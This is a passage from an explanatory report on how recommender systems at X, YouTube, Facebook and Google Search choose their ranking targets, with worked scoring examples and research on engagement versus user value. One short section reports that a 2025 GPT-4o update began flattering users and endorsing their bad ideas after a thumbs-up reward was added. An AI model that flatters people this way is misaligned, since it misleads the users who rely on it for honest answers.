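| Report | −0.037 | −0.111 | −0.023 | −0.070 |
| Score | 0.081 | 0.309 | 0.052 | 0.095 |

The provocative post scores higher both times, although she is three times as likely to report it as the calm post and less than a third as likely to like it. X's cut in the reply weight only narrowed the gap. The calm post would come first if the reply weight fell below about 3.3 and the other two August weights stayed the same.

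Under the 2023 weights, a post also scored higher when its author kept an argument going in the replies. If the author of the provocative post responded to a third of the replies, the probability of a reply that the author responds to would be 1%. At a weight of 75, this would add 0.75 to the score, more than all the other terms combined.

These probabilities are invented, and a real score has many more terms, any of which could reverse the result. Replies are also not always hostile. A friend's request for restaurant tips may attract many, and the formula gives a helpful answer the same weight as an insult. Audits of X's feed are needed to establish whether it favours provocative posts in practice.

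### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will react in a particular way. The formula does not use the number of likes and reports a post has already received, so a new report subtracts nothing directly from the score. In August 2026 the report weight was 468 times the like weight, and a mistaken claim soon spread that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, and a long comment in the code itself both explain the mistake.

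Rare reactions need large weights to have much effect. If a report had a weight of −0.5, the calm post's 1 in 10,000 chance of a report would lower its score by 0.00005, which would almost never change the order of two posts. With a weight of −234, that chance lowers the score by 0.023, a little under half of what the chance of a like adds. JOPR notes that the code lists each action's typical frequency as one reason for the size of its weight.

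The ratio of 468 compares the formula's weights on the predicted chances of a report and a like. If the predicted chance of a report rises by one percentage point, the score falls by 2.34, and even a like predicted with certainty would add only 0.5. Coordinated reports could also harm a post indirectly, by changing the data that X uses to train the ranker or by triggering a moderation system.

### The Grok-based ranker

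The heavy ranker of 2023 used several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement. Its replacement, Phoenix, is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. X's sister company xAI adapted the design from Grok-1, a language model it had released earlier. Phoenix uses the user's recent likes, replies, shares and other actions to predict how she will react to each candidate. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the readme of the May release, states that the company removed every hand-engineered feature and most of the hand-written rules.

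The system still has two stages, retrieval and ranking. One source supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. For posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, one network turns the user's history into a vector, another turns each post into a vector, and the system retrieves the posts whose vectors have the highest dot products with the user's. The ranking stage receives a few thousand candidates, and the user sees about 35 posts.

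During scoring, Phoenix compares each candidate with the user's history but not with the other candidates. A post therefore gets the same score whatever else is in the batch, so X can store the scores and reuse them if the user refreshes her feed within three minutes.

After the change of model, xAI gives the final score as the sum of each action's predicted probability times its weight, as in 2023. But the number of predicted reactions has grown. The May readme lists 15, including likes, replies and expanding a photo, and JOPR counted about sixty in August.

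PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to release the code for X's new algorithm within a week and update it every four weeks. The first version appeared on 20 January. A release on 15 May added a small trained version of Phoenix that outsiders could run. According to Hello AI's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again*, that release still showed the formula without the numbers. The August release included the numbers and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

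### Adjustments after the sum

The weighted sum does not fix the final order. In the August code, X made five adjustments to it:

1. It squeezed posts with negative totals into a narrow band just above zero. They kept their order among themselves but ranked below every other post.
2. It could lift one post by a little-known author to around the fifteenth place. The author had to have fewer than 1,000 followers and the post fewer than 1,000 views. By early December X had raised the limit to 50,000 followers, and it tried such posts only on people who read their language.
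3. It reduced the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The first kept its full score, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75% and so on, down to a minimum of 25%.
4. It multiplied the scores of posts by strangers by 0.75. The same discount applied to replies and reposts from accounts the user follows.
5. It chose a varied set from roughly the top 150 posts, giving up some score to avoid posts that closely resembled one another.

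The third adjustment follows the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of the author's posts higher in the list.

In the example, the provocative post still ranks above the calm one if it comes from a stranger and the calm one from a friend, since its score falls to 0.095 × 0.75 = 0.071 and the calm post's is 0.052. If it is also the stranger's second post in the list, its score falls to 0.044 and it ranks below the calm post.

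Another rule changes a weight before the sum. When two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for their original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. If both posts in the example came from mutual contacts, the calm one would score 0.127 and the provocative one 0.545. The bonus adds most to posts that already have a high predicted chance of a reply, so it favours friends who provoke her over friends whose posts she enjoys without replying.

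### Who sets the weights

A platform can change a weight by editing a number, but it has to retrain the model to change what it predicts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) calls this stage of ranking a design choice that a platform can easily change. Twitter adjusted the weights so often that it stored the formula separately from the code, and it had updated the published file once by the time Narayanan wrote about it in 2023.

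Any table of X's weights needs a date because the weights change quickly. Between August and early December 2026, the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. The first two steps increased its size by exactly 10% each, the third barely changed it, and the last added 5%. It looks as if engineers were adjusting the weight and watching the results of live tests, although X has not published the tests. The like weight also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708.

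*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) takes a more systematic approach and considers three properties of each reaction. The first is value-faithfulness, or how much more likely a user is to react this way to a post she values than to one she doesn't. A like is more value-faithful than a click, because people click on many things that turn out to be worthless. The second is noise, or how much the predictions would vary if the model were trained on a different sample of data. The third is strategy-robustness, or how hard it is for authors to get the reaction without making a better post.

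Predicted report rates are noisy because the training data contains few reports, and the large weight magnifies any error. If the model estimated the provocative post's chance of a report at 0.05% instead of 0.03%, an error of two in ten thousand, the post's August score would drop from 0.095 to 0.048, and the calm post would rank higher.

Replies are the easiest of the three reactions in the example for an author to game, because a question or an insult is enough to attract them. X has tried to deal with this separately from the weights. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that in July 2026 X was using Grok to remove accounts from its revenue-sharing programme for authors if they solicited engagement.

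On 19 November X added labels, initially switched off, for posts that push people to reply, share or click. By early December the system was looking up these labels for the top 200 candidates each time it built a feed. X says ranking ignores predicted replies to posts labelled as reply bait. Without its reply term, the provocative post scores −0.055 under the August weights and drops to the bottom of the list. The public code omits the last switch in the ranking, however, so outsiders cannot tell whether the penalty is in force. The labels also require Grok to make the difficult distinction between reply bait and honest questions.

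### The turn to reading time

In October 2026 Musk announced two changes that would make X less dependent on likes, reposts and replies. X would better predict how long users will look at a post, and it would identify posts that they read from beginning to end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X had not explained the rollout or how much weight the new predictions would have relative to the existing ones.

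The August formula already included viewing time, and its weight of 0.004 per second matters more than its size suggests, because few users like any given post but everyone who sees it spends some time on it. If the model's prediction enters the sum directly in seconds, a post that holds the user for ten extra seconds gains 0.04, nearly the whole gap between the calm post and the provocative one. A thoughtful post that takes a while to read could therefore overtake an insult that takes two seconds.

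The effect could equally be the opposite. When Narayanan examined the 2023 weights, he was glad to find no prediction of whether a user would pause on a post. In his view, optimising for such involuntary reactions spreads trashy content that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. Predicting whether people finish a post partly answers this objection, because reading to the end is usually more deliberate than pausing. But it also favours short posts. The outcome depends on the weights, which X had not announced.

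### What published code cannot reveal

Twitter's 2023 code release did not let outsiders "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users", as Twitter had said it would. It included code for training the ranker, but not the trained model or the records of users' behaviour the model had learned from. Narayanan explains that Twitter could not have released either without violating users' privacy. Without them, nobody outside Twitter could work out why a particular post had reached a particular person. Twitter also withheld most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking posts, because it feared that people would use the code to evade detection.

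The missing data matter more than the missing code. Narayanan argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets, because the patterns that drive the recommendations are in the data.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, measured the gaps in the version X published in 2025, which ran to about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code until they found its origin or the trail left the release. It left the release at 13 points, where the code relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. They also sorted the components into four classes:

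- **Fully inspectable:** the release contains both the logic and the numbers.
- **Parameter-dependent:** the logic is visible, but X sets the numbers elsewhere. The 0.75 discount for strangers was in this class, because the live system could override the published value.
- **Interface only:** the code calls an outside service, such as Grok, and shows what comes back but not how the service decides.
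- **Opaque:** the code mentions the component by name and nothing more.

The components that filter and rank posts fell mainly into the last two classes, and more of them did after X added Grok to the system. Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings in old code that the live system no longer used. A reader could have mistaken these for part of the current algorithm.

The August 2026 release filled some of these gaps, most importantly by including the weights. According to *What's missing* (2026), an unofficial inventory, the release left out the live version of Phoenix, the prompts for X's content classifiers and several of the cutoffs for deciding how severe a violation is. The small version of Phoenix lets researchers study the design, but it does not produce the predictions used in anyone's feed. The weights are also less informative than they would be with a simpler ranker,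 because they do not show how Phoenix arrives at the probabilities it learns from behaviour. Similarly, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that an earlier release left it unclear what part Grok played in choosing posts for the feed.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the January code was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of transparency (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). That criticism is too harsh for the August release, which let outsiders check claims such as the one about 468 likes. X also introduced a tool that shows regular posters whether X has applied labels to their accounts or posts. But outsiders still cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

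Even complete and authentic code would not show how many people a post reaches. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warns against assuming that those posts reached two to four times as many people. A higher score moves a post up some feeds and makes no difference in others, and the reactions it gets affect where it appears next, so the gain in reach could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold. An A/B test could measure the gain, but only X can run one on its feed.

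## How the chosen target changed YouTube, Facebook and Google Search

Outsiders know more about the effects of a ranker's target at YouTube, Facebook and Google Search than at X, because of company posts and papers, leaked memos and an antitrust trial. These sources are good evidence of which target each company chose and how it later revised that target, but weaker evidence of what the target caused, because the companies rarely changed one thing at a time.

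### YouTube drops clicks

Early in 2011, YouTube's engineers were using machine learning to maximize clicks, and views rose fast. Cristos Goodrow, who had just taken charge of search and recommendations, described the problem in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. She would go back and try another video, which might be no better. If she was misled four times before she found the fight, that counted as five views instead of the one view counted if she had found it at once.

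On 15 March 2012 YouTube began choosing suggested videos by watch time. Views fell by about 20% in a day. Goodrow said that just as many people kept visiting the site and that watch time rose significantly. In a post that August, YouTube also reported an immediate rise in total viewing time. On 12 October YouTube (2012) announced the same change for search. It summed up its search experiments as "less clicking, more watching" but gave no figures.

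Outside figures from 2012 only partly agree. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* put the average time per video at 3.95 minutes, up from 3.39 in January, but reported that total time on the site had fallen along with views. Business Insider cites a much larger rise, from one minute to four in a year. VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* reports that YouTube's share of online video views had dropped to 33.2% by September, its lowest in over three years, although time per viewer had grown over the previous year. It seems safe to conclude that people clicked less and stayed longer with each video. The effect on total viewing is less certain, and none of these figures measures whether viewers were happier. YouTube inferred that they were from the extra watching, which also gave it more chances to show advertisements.

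YouTube's target was the length of the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched after the suggested video. Some video makers misunderstood this. A few shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this might backfire. Makers of misleading videos lost income immediately, and one called Goodrow to complain that he had quit his job to make videos and would now have to go back to work.

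### Estimating watch time from weighted clicks

The ranker that Covington and Adams described in 2016 predicts watch time with a small change to an ordinary click predictor. A click predictor trains on videos that people were shown, each labelled 1 if the viewer clicked and 0 if not. YouTube kept those labels but weighted each clicked video by how long the viewer watched it, and gave each unclicked video a weight of 1.

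Suppose YouTube shows videos of a certain kind N times and gets k clicks, and the watch times after those clicks add up to S minutes. If the model predicts the same probability q for all of them, its loss is

−S × ln(q) − (N − k) × ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the value of q with the smallest loss:

q ÷ (1 − q) = S ÷ (N − k)

The left-hand side is the weighted model's odds of a click. YouTube wants the expected watch time per showing, S ÷ N. The two are nearly equal when few people click, because N − k is then close to N. With 1,000 showings, 50 clicks and an average of 4 minutes per click, S is 200 minutes. The odds are 200 ÷ 950, or 0.21, and the true expected watch time is 0.20 minutes.

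In logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, the network produces a score z, and the odds are e^z. YouTube therefore trains the model as a click predictor and ranks videos by e^z when it serves them.

*Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* sets out the exact relationship, which is that the weighted odds equal the average watch time after a click multiplied by the ordinary odds of a click. If p is the chance of a click, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − p). That can put two videos in the wrong order:

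| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | True expected minutes | Ranker's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| B | 10% | 10 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The error favours the video that attracts more clicks, which is the problem YouTube was trying to fix. It should seldom matter in practice, because at a click rate of 5% the estimate is only about 5% too high.

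YouTube's viewers could also press thumbs-up or answer surveys, but the 2016 researchers trained on watches because they had orders of magnitude more of them. The drawback is that watch data doesn't distinguish a viewer who watches for an hour and regrets it from one who is glad she did.

### Adding satisfaction to the target

*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside YouTube came to believe that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube told Bergen and Shaw that it had changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it also had an internal measure called quality watch time, but staff had not settled on a definition of quality.

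*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong et al., 2019) describes a YouTube ranker that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings of recommendations. The system combines these predictions by weighted multiplication, whereas X adds its predictions together, and engineers tune the weights by hand. The paper does not give the weights, so readers cannot tell how much watch time YouTube was willing to give up for a higher survey rating.

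One network usually makes all these predictions from shared inner layers. That can hurt accuracy when the targets have little in common, since the features that predict a click may be of little use for predicting a like. Zhao and colleagues replaced part of the shared network with several smaller ones, called experts. For each target, a separate gate learns how much to draw on each expert. They tested this design on YouTube's users against ordinary shared networks:

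| Network | Multiplications per prediction | Time watching recommended videos | Survey ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, larger | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

The changes are relative to a shared network with 3.7 million multiplications. In a separate live test, adding a small side network that learned the effect of a video's position raised engagement by 0.24%, while giving the position directly to the main network lowered it by 0.07%.

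The test in the table compared network designs. It shows that a more accurate model can raise viewing and survey ratings together, though a company that has already built its best model may still have to choose between more viewing and higher ratings. The test does not show whether adding satisfaction targets worked, because it did not include a ranker trained on engagement alone.

In 2021 Goodrow wrote on YouTube's blog that the company measured "valued watchtime", the time spent on videos that viewers rated four or five stars in a survey. Few viewers answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict the missing answers and tested its predictions against real answers it had not used in training.

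An obvious weakness of surveys is that people who seek out an extreme video tend to like it. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that the latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Goodrow similarly conceded that viewers may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, which YouTube does not want to recommend. Viewers can also join together to dislike a video, as they did with YouTube's own 2018 review of the year to protest its policies.

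YouTube therefore overrides the target for some subjects. Paid evaluators judge whether videos are misleading or harmful, and a model extends their judgements to the rest of the site. The recommender then demotes videos that the model classes as borderline. YouTube reports that after it began doing this in 2019, American viewers spent 70% less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

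Sources disagree about how much the watch-time target had promoted such videos. Bergen and Shaw report the critics' view but give no measurement to support it. Goodrow replied that borderline videos are not more engaging on average, and that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid content. If that figure is right, recommending the demoted videos had slightly reduced how much people watched overall, and the problem would lie more in the ranker's predictions than in watch time as a goal. But the figure comes from the company, and it is an average, so it could hide a minority of viewers who watched a great deal of this material.

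### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal he gave Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a commercial motive as well in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been posting less about their own lives for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. In a training video, an employee gave both this reason and the ethical one.

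Facebook called its new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI, and scored it in points:

| Interaction | Points in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The ranker applied similar weights to predicted reactions, using the kind of weighted score described in the last section.

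Like X's formula, the scheme did not distinguish friendly comments from angry ones. BuzzFeed's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. If all of them counted as significant, they were worth 480,000 points before multipliers, the same as 480,000 likes.

Facebook largely met its goals by its own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved, while time spent fell as predicted. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

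### What Facebook's researchers reported

Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 that the new ranking favoured divisive posts and put his staff under pressure to make bad content. He had a business interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists took him seriously. They described "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

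Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had even shifted their policy positions.

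The documents show that the parties said these things and that Facebook knew, but not how much angrier politics became as a result. The 80% figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party has good reason to blame an algorithm for its attacks. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in the share of insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier under any ranking.

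Facebook's own tests are better evidence because they changed the ranking while the news stayed the same. One part of the ranking formula, "downstream MSI", promoted posts that were likely to draw comments or shares after being reshared. In early tests, reducing it for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed going further. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI two years earlier as a stand-in for users' well-being, and was now turning down a remedy for its side effects because MSI might fall. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

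In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan reports that Facebook cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 in 2020 but left the weight of comments high. He suspects that this favoured posts designed to start arguments, but says the leaked documents are not enough to confirm it.

Early in 2021 Facebook also asked users which posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model on their answers. Posts that reached more people were more likely to be bad for the world. The first version of the model reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one.

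### The angry reaction

*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) revealed from internal documents that in 2017, a year before the MSI change, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as five likes. Facebook reasoned that a user who picks an emoji cares more than one who taps "like". The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes one employee's warning that this could fill feeds with more controversial posts than agreeable ones.

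The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the headline exaggerated the role of anger. People used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so at equal weights it contributed proportionally more points. This is a fair response to the claim that anger drove Facebook as a whole. It is less convincing for political news, because posts about subjects such as immigration probably draw a larger share of angry reactions than baby photographs do.

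Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were no less active on the platform. Since the change seems to have done almost no harm to the business, a trade-off between safety and business does not easily explain the three-year delay.

Facebook argued that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said Andy Stone, a spokesman. In a statement carried in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company also said that engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that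 Facebook had a team to deal with them.

Facebook's researchers had written in the memos that the company's formula rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and political parties were adjusting to it. Stone was answering a much larger claim, which the researchers had not made, that Facebook caused the world's divisions. Backstrom came close to agreeing with the researchers when he said that the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

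### Raters and clicks at Google

Google Search also used people's behaviour, but checked it against judgements from paid raters. Much of what is known about this comes from *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case that the Justice Department and a group of states brought in 2020. Google engineers testified in 2023, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search.

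Google turns its raters' grades into an information satisfaction score. Engineers use this score to decide whether a proposed change improves the results, and some ranking models train on it.

Google Search uses clicks mainly through Navboost, which counts how often people chose each result for a given query over the past 13 months. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, testified that Navboost helps cut tens of thousands of candidate pages to a few hundred. Slower models then rescore the best 20 or 30. One of these models, RankEmbed, learned from both search logs and raters' scores.

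In an internal presentation from 2016, shown at the trial, the presenter made the case for clicks by explaining that Google hardly looked at documents and instead watched how people reacted to them. The presenter admitted that this was a gross simplification.

Raters and clicks can plausibly correct each other's mistakes. A rater who reads a page can mark it down if the content does not match the title, and clicks can show what most people mean by an ambiguous query. This may be why Google Search did not have a crisis over clicks like YouTube's, although that is an inference. Public sources do not show how much raters and clicks each contribute to the final ranking.

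### Click data as an advantage of scale

Google paid Apple and other companies billions of dollars a year to make it the default search engine on their devices and browsers. Mehta reasoned that the defaults brought queries to Google, the queries produced clicks, and the clicks improved its results, which helped it keep its users and afford further payments. Rivals could not get enough queries to catch up.

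Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much click data as Google collected for Navboost in 13 months.

The gap matters most for rare queries, which have the fewest clicks to learn from. In an analysis of 3.7 million distinct queries, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. So for most rare queries, Google had at least some click data while Bing had none.

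Google replied that additional data brings diminishing returns, and some of the evidence supports this. Google had cut the clicks Navboost kept from 18 months to 13, so it evidently thought it could do without the oldest five. A later version of RankEmbed outperformed earlier models after training on a hundredth of the data. Mehta nevertheless found that scale mattered. Both positions can be right, since a company with 13 months of Google's clicks may gain little from more, while a company with a sixteenth as many would gain a lot. Nobody has yet tested how much a rival would improve if it had Google's data.

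In September 2025 Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He ordered it to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some of its user-interaction data, including data behind Navboost and RankEmbed. Google could keep its ranking models and its advertising data.

Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google replied in October that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law. If the court accepts that argument, the data-sharing order loses its legal basis.

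Both sides wanted a quick appeal and jointly asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Meanwhile, they were still arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the remedies, and Google complained that the enforcers' proposals went beyond what Mehta had ordered (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

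### Thumbs and flattery in GPT-4o

A language model can go wrong in a similar way when its developer adds users' approval to its training. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had started flattering people and endorsing their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI said in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had released it despite some expert testers finding the model's behaviour slightly off, because offline evaluations looked good and users in a small A/B test liked the new version. Since users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, OpenAI believed that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. The new reward and the flattery are both documented,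 but the link between them is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and the update changed too many things at once to show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

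## The gap between what users engage with and what they say they want

In 2018 Facebook largely met its own targets for meaningful interactions, yet many users said in surveys that their feeds had got worse. The company may have cared more about revenue than about its users' happiness, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the problem would remain even if a platform wanted only to make its users happy, because it has to judge their happiness from their behaviour.

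### The two-selves model

Kleinberg and his co-authors compare the platform to a party host. A guest finishes a bowl of crisps almost without noticing. The host sees the empty bowl and refills it, although the guest may have hoped someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

In one model of this gap, a user looking at one item after another has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay or leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep the user there.

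Four numbers describe a visit:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she still wants more.
- **W** is the value of what she could be doing instead.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- **p** is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this moreishness.

At first the reflective self is getting something out of the visit. This phase lasts 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to her. Once she has had enough, she stays only until an item fails to hook her. That takes another p ÷ (1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the two phases together gives

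items seen = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

value of the visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that she wants five items on average. The table shows what happens if the platform changes its content:

| Content | p | q | Items seen | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
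| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

In the last two rows, the platform records the same eight items, but one visit is worth four times as much to the user as the other. An A/B test that measured only visit length would rate the two changes equally.

If the platform keeps increasing the moreishness of its content, the number of items rises to ten when p is about 0.83. By then the visit is worth nothing to her, and any further increase makes her stop opening the app. The platform would see engagement climb steadily until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing the platform can change, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

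Tempting content can still be good for people. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raised the value of each item from 2 to 2.4, the visit would be worth 6 instead of the original 5. Engagement can also be a misleading measure without temptation, as when someone watches a long series of instructional videos because the site did not offer her a short one that answered her question. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all content has roughly the same value. A site that carries both lectures and celebrity gossip is unlikely to meet those conditions.

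A platform can look for signs of moreishness without surveying everyone. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to leave. If many people leave as soon as they see a reminder to take a break, they probably already wanted to leave. Longer visits from fewer people are another warning sign, since some users may have decided on reflection to stay away.

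Users could also try to correct the platform themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers a user who knows that an algorithm is learning from her and wants to steer it. Suppose she wants calm music while she works, but once music starts, she listens to ten songs if it is lively and only four if it is calm. An algorithm that maximises the number of songs played will keep choosing lively music until she accepts it less than 40% of the time. She therefore has to refuse it most of the time, even when she is tempted.

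### Inferring value from several behaviours

The two-selves model uses a single measure of engagement, the number of items seen. Real platforms record many reactions, and some are better evidence of value than others. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) presents a way to learn how much each reaction reveals about value, so that engineers do not have to guess how much weight to give it. Milli, Belli and Hardt tested the method on millions of Twitter users.

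"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" treats whether a user values a recommendation as a hidden yes-or-no fact. Its method needs one behaviour, called the anchor, whose meaning the designers are confident about. For Twitter's notifications, the anchor was clicking "See less often", on the assumption that nobody does this to a notification they value.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a rarely used button can help to interpret other behavior. Suppose half of all notifications are unwanted, and users click the button only on unwanted ones, 2% of the time. If they click it on 0.1% of the notifications that led to a retweet, about 5% of those notifications were unwanted (0.1 ÷ 2). A retweet therefore means about a 95% chance that the user valued the notification.

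The calculation is wrong if a behaviour also makes people more likely to use the button. Many users open a notification to see what it is before deciding they want fewer like it. Suppose the button rate among opened notifications is 1.4%. The same arithmetic implies that 70% of them were unwanted, which would make opening a notification a sign that the user didn't want it. But if users click the button on 4% of the unwanted notifications they open, the correct figure is 35%.

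This correction greatly changed the results from three days of Twitter data. The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given each behaviour. Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed a probability of 0.5 before observing any behaviour.

| Behaviour | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
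| Following a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liking | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeting | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Staying on the tweet for over 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The model also learns from combinations of behaviour. If a user opened a notification from her phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the probability that she valued the notification was 0.91. If she was already in the app when she clicked, the probability after a long stay was only 0.64, since she might have stayed anyway. A weighted sum of separate reactions cannot capture this difference.

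There is little reason to trust the exact probabilities. The researchers estimated them by assuming that notifications Twitter had sent at random had no value to anyone. They checked that the estimates ranked the behaviours in a sensible order, but did not compare the results with survey answers.

The high figure for replies shows how much the results depend on the anchor. Someone who replies to a notification in anger may not think of clicking "See less often", and the model then counts her reply as evidence of value. In effect, "value" means that the user did not ask for less. A different anchor would change that meaning, but a positive anchor is no easier to find. Milli, Belli and Hardt point out that people sometimes like a tweet only to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

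### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

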